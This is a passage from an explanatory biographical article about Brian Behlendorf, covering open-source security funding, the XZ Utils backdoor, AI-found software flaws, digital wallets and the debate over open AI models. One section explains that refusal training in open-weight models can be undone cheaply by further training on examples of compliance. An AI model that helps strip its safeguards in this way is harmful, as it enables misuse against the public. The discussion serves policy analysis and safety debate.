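Behlendorf disagreed with people who thought the answer was simply to pay open-source developers. He told TechTarget that most people write open-source code because their jobs call for it, and that the shortage was of money for security work, which few developers would do for their own needs. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) gives another reason for doubt, citing research that suggests the growing size and complexity of software may matter more than the number of people working on it. Behlendorf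 had made a similar point in 2000, when he called for less software.

He also opposed the European Union's draft Cyber Resilience Act in early 2023 because it would have put expensive duties on people merely for publishing certain open-source code. The final law, from 2024, puts most duties on businesses that sell products.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In March 2024, ten months after Behlendorf stopped running OpenSSF, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Somebody had hidden a backdoor in it that would let them run commands on other people's servers.

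XZ Utils had one overworked volunteer maintainer. Over about two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches, while other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly. The maintainer eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. When Freund found the backdoor, it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few servers in everyday use.

Sigstore would not have stopped this, because Jia Tan was entitled to publish releases and the signature would have been genuine. Scorecard could have flagged that nobody else was reviewing the changes, but that is true of many honest projects, and an attacker with several accounts can fake a review.

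Another OpenSSF project, SLSA, might have done better. It produces a signed record of the source code and process that went into a release. Part of the XZ backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code, so a release built automatically from the public code would not have contained a working backdoor. Arnaud Le Hors of IBM told Cybersecurity Dive that SLSA would help with such attacks. But an attacker could still put the whole backdoor in the public code and hope nobody read it closely.

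Paying a second trusted maintainer for XZ Utils would have addressed the weakness that Jia Tan exploited. Alpha-Omega's early grants went mostly to established foundations, and XZ Utils did not belong to one.

### When AI finds the flaws

While he was general manager, Behlendorf warned in a keynote speech of security threats from AI systems like ChatGPT, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Membership Growth Signals Technical Communities’ Continued Commitment to Investing in Security*. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Update Q4 2023* reported that OpenSSF agreed in August 2023 to advise the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest to build AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help. OpenSSF's 2023 brief describes its role in the contest without mentioning Behlendorf.

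DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source code and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

Maintainers were meanwhile receiving AI-written reports that were much less useful. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) includes an example with a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reported flaws on 1 February 2026.

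The reports then improved but remained numerous. Stenberg now finds them often accurate, but he finds AI weak at judging whether a bug is a security risk. Several people may run the same tool and report the same bug. He needs hours or days to assess each report. The reports rarely include a fix, although fixing a bug is usually quick once he has confirmed it.

Other projects have had similar trouble. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said in May 2026 that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey, which found that low-quality AI submissions affected large projects most and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

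AI companies have paid for some of the response. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. GitHub and Microsoft have also tried checking AI findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how their pilot cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

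## AI strategy, digital wallets and nonprofit boards

Behlendorf's next two jobs, also at the Linux Foundation, overlapped. By 29 February 2024 he was its chief AI strategist. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) lists him with that title among the people at a meeting that day. He also became chief technology officer of the OpenWallet Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that began in 2023. The undated notice of his appointment directly follows one dated 12 December 2023 in the OpenWallet Foundation's *Announcements*. According to the notice, he would "continue to advise" the Linux Foundation on AI, so the AI work came first.

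How long he kept either job is less clear. The latest firm evidence that he held the AI title dates from 19 November 2024, when he attended another meeting that Mozilla helped to organise. Profiles on the websites of the World Economic Forum and Constellation Research still listed both jobs in 2026. They may be out of date, because both also put him on the board of the Mozilla Foundation, whose own page no longer listed him in July 2026. His best-supported recent post is on the board of the EFF, which still listed him as vice chair in June 2026.

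### Proving one fact with a wallet

A digital wallet is an app that holds things like identity cards, diplomas and payment cards in a form that other computers can check. Suppose a woman wants to buy wine online. If she sends the shop a scan of her driving licence, the shop learns her name, address and date of birth, when all it needs to know is that she is old enough. With a well-designed wallet, the sale could go like this:

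1. The licensing office has already put a digital licence on her phone. It has signed the licence in a way that lets her show one fact, such as "over 18", without the rest.
2. The shop asks her wallet for proof that she is over 18.
3. The wallet shows her the request. If she agrees, it sends that fact with the office's signature, and proves that the licence belongs to her phone.
4. The shop checks the signature using a key that the office has published. It does not have to contact the office, so the office does not learn where she buys wine.

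This works only if the office, the wallet and the shop use compatible formats. The OpenWallet Foundation develops open-source components that others can build into their wallets so that they don't depend on one supplier, according to Ledger Insights' *OpenWallet Foundation to merge into LF Decentralized Trust*. It does not make a wallet of its own. Its sponsors include Mastercard, Visa and Huawei. In May 2024 the Linux Foundation (2024) and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, announced plans for a separate forum where governments could discuss wallets with companies and standards bodies.

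In a statement that the OpenWallet Foundation published with his appointment, Behlendorf called the wallet "the key user interface for manifesting human agency". He said it had to be compatible, portable, available worldwide and compliant with regulations. The wine buyer gains some agency, because she sees what the shop wants, can refuse, and gives away less if she agrees. But good software can only limit what a wallet reveals, not settle who is entitled to ask. If every shop asks for the same proof, she can refuse only by going without wine. Websites that never used to ask for proof of age may also start to, because it is easy to provide.

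On 1 January 2027 the OpenWallet Foundation will follow Hyperledger into LF Decentralized Trust.

### The open letter of 2023

In October 2023, as the British government prepared to host a summit on AI safety, Mozilla and Columbia University organised an open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Behlendorf's is the 22nd of its 1,821 signatures. He was a director of the Mozilla Foundation at the time.

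The signatories' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Openly available AI models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them.
2. Proprietary technology carries the same risks.
3. Public access and scrutiny make technology safer.
4. Rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power, which hurts competition and innovation.
5. Open models can inform public debate and improve policy.

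They concluded that openness is essential to AI safety, "an antidote, not a poison".

People can abuse proprietary models too, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can close an abuser's account, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. The claim about scrutiny rests on past experience with technology, and in software that experience is mixed. The Log4j flaw spread even though the code was public, but Andres Freund could trace the XZ Utils backdoor because he could inspect the package. Publishing code allows competent people to review it but doesn't ensure that they will. Few people favour the wrong kind of regulation, so the warning against it is hard to dispute.

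The signatories also criticized a view that is easy to reject, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the *only* protection against large-scale harm. Someone could agree with them and still want developers to hold back a few of the most capable models.

### What counts as open

The letter did not define "open", and its signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open-source AI. The first Columbia Convening, on 29 February 2024, brought together more than 40 people to work on the question. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) came out of that meeting in May. Behlendorf was one of its 16 authors, along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Stefano Maffulli, head of the Open Source Initiative. The paper does not specify who wrote which part,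 so Behlendorf's own contribution cannot be identified from it.

Much of the difficulty comes from model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Apache's users could find a faulty line in the source code, change it and share the patch, but a large model has billions of weights, and usually no single one encodes a particular fact or behavior. If a developer has trained a model on someone's personal information and that person withdraws consent, the developer has no simple way to remove the information without retraining the model. Basdevant and colleagues mention attempts to develop models more like open-source software, with contributors sending in patches to the weights and maintainers merging them.

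It isn't obvious what a model's "source code" is, either. Some developers compare training to compiling, the step that turns source code into a program a computer can run. On that view, the training data is part of the source, and an open-weight model resembles a program given away without its source code. Others point out that people often adapt a model without its original data, by training it a little further on new examples. The weights then look more like the source, because they are what people modify.

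Basdevant and colleagues did not settle this, but they divided a model into its parts so that people could ask how open each part is. The table applies their three main components to OLMo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in February 2024.

| Component | What it includes | What the institute released |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Training text, examples and human ratings for later tuning, test questions | The full datasets |
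| Code | Programs that prepare the data and train, test and run the model | Training and evaluation code, among other things |
| Weights | The finished model, plus versions saved during training | Models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and over 500 saved versions |

If OLMo repeats a false claim, an outside researcher can search the training text for it and check when in training the model began to repeat it. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 but not its training data, so a researcher could examine the model's behaviour and weights but could not trace a false claim to its source.

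The framework also covers the rest of an AI product, from the chips and basic software underneath to the user interface, standing instructions and usage logs on top. Each part can have its own documentation, licence and safeguards. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, ruled that Llama 2's licence did not qualify as open source. Other developers release weights under the Apache licence, but Basdevant and colleagues warned that a licence written for code may not suit weights, which are closer to data. Even someone with every component may not be able to afford the chips to retrain a large model.

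Basdevant and colleagues deliberately set no minimum for calling a model open. Their framework is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for challenging a company that releases only the weights and advertises its model as "open source". Two other efforts set requirements. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, from March 2024, has three classes, and a model reaches the top one only if every component is available under an open licence. Behlendorf was the foundation's chief AI strategist by then, but Basdevant and colleagues do not list him among the framework's six authors. The Open Source Initiative published its own definition later that year, based on the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system.

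### Weights that nobody can recall

The paper gives more space than the letter did to the case against releasing weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, on examples of it complying, until it stops refusing. Basdevant and colleagues reported that this takes "very cheap additional training", and that safety researchers had shown existing safety methods to be worthless against a malicious person who has the weights.

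A developer also cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Old versions of Log4j are still in circulation too, but anyone running one has good reason to replace it, whereas a criminal has an incentive to keep a model that no longer refuses anything.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of the second Columbia Convening, held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, offers several replies. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists Behlendorf among the participants but not in the working group that spent six weeks preparing for the meeting. He is also not among the 20 names on the proceedings. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) thank the participants collectively as co-authors, but that is not enough to attribute the findings to him.

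One reply is that safety depends on the whole system and the setting in which people use it. A request for an email telling staff to confirm their passwords looks the same to a model whether it comes from a fraudster or from a company testing its employees. A filter on incoming email, or a bank's checks on a payment, may have more information to work with. This is a good argument for building better defences around models, which help honest developers but do less to stop a fraudster who can run a private copy with no filter. Honest developers who use open models also have extra work. Most closed models available online come with some safety filters, while users of open models often have to assemble their own from tools that do not work well together.

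Another reply is that outsiders can do safety research on open models that they could not do on closed ones. François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google DeepMind released in 2024 to break down the internal activity of its open-weight Gemma 2 models into parts that people can interpret. They add that developers with their own copy need not worry that a supplier will change the model without warning. Critics object to this same lack of outside control because it means nobody can recall a released model.

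François and colleagues also quote a 2024 article by Jack Cable and Aeva Black of CISA, who compared open models to published hacking tools. Security experts generally think such tools help defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers would get them anyway. The comparison is weaker for the most capable models, because a skilled attacker might write a hacking tool alone but could not afford to train such a model.

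Basdevant and colleagues describe a more careful test that other researchers had proposed. It measures an open model's "marginal risk", the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed studies of open models' risks and found that many lacked the evidence to show any marginal risk.

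That was a reasonable reply to alarm about the models of early 2024, but the answer can change as models improve. In proceedings updated in April 2025, François and colleagues wrote that open models performed "nearly on par with the leading closed models". They meant this in favour of open models, but it also means that criminals can download better ones. By 2026, DARPA's contest and the bug reports to curl had shown that AI could find real flaws in open-source code. Defenders need that ability, and so far they may be getting more from it than attackers are. But attackers want it too, and they could use a model with its refusals removed. The letter's general claim that openness makes technology safer does not settle whether a developer should release the weights of a particular model.

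### Speaking for himself

Behlendorf signed the letter and wrote the paper with others, so neither is a reliable guide to his personal views. His individual statements on AI are fewer and less specific. They include the keynote warning from his time at OpenSSF and a 2024 CoinDesk podcast. According to Chartable's *The Evolution of AI From Information Challenges to Overload With Brian Behlendorf*, he discussed how to establish identity and build trust in AI models now that people have too much information instead of too little. Digital wallets also deal with identity, so his two jobs had at least that subject in common.

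Neither the podcast's description nor his OpenWallet statement mentions catastrophic risk from AI. The letter refers to "society-scale harm", but 1,820 other people signed it, and it doesn't show how likely he thinks such harm is.

### What a director can take credit for

Behlendorf joined the board of the EFF, the digital-rights group, in 2013. He was chair when it chose Cindy Cohn to replace Shari Steele as executive director, according to eWeek's *Cindy Cohn to Take the Helm of EFF Digital Rights Group*. Steele left the job in 2015. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, later succeeded Behlendorf as chair, and he became vice chair. The EFF's announcement of the change is undated, but it came before the Supreme Court decided the copyright dispute between Google and Oracle in April 2021. Gigi Sohn has since become chair.

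He joined the board of the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, in 2003. It is unclear when he left. He was still a director when the OpenWallet Foundation announced his appointment, in or after December 2023, but the Mozilla Foundation no longer listed him in July 2026. When Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker gave up her board seats, Mozilla announced several changes to its boards but did not mention him.

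According to the EFF, in 2013 he was also on the boards of CollabNet and Benetech, a nonprofit that develops software for social causes. In 2021 he joined the board of the Filecoin Foundation, which supports a data-storage network with its own cryptocurrency. He had ruled out a coin for Hyperledger, which he was still running for most of that year.

A director helps govern an organisation but usually does not do its daily work. The EFF describes its directors' job as adopting sound governance and financial policies so that the group has the resources for its mission. Behlendorf shares the credit or blame for decisions a board made while he was on it, but not the credit for a lawsuit that the EFF's lawyers won or a feature that Mozilla's programmers wrote. Either group may also have taken positions he did not share.

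Steele deserves more credit than Behlendorf for the EFF's growth. Its annual budget rose from less than $1 million in 1999 to almost $9 million in 2014–15, and its membership from under 2,000 to over 24,000. Steele ran the organisation throughout that period. Behlendorf was chair by the end of it, but had been on the board for only about two of those years.
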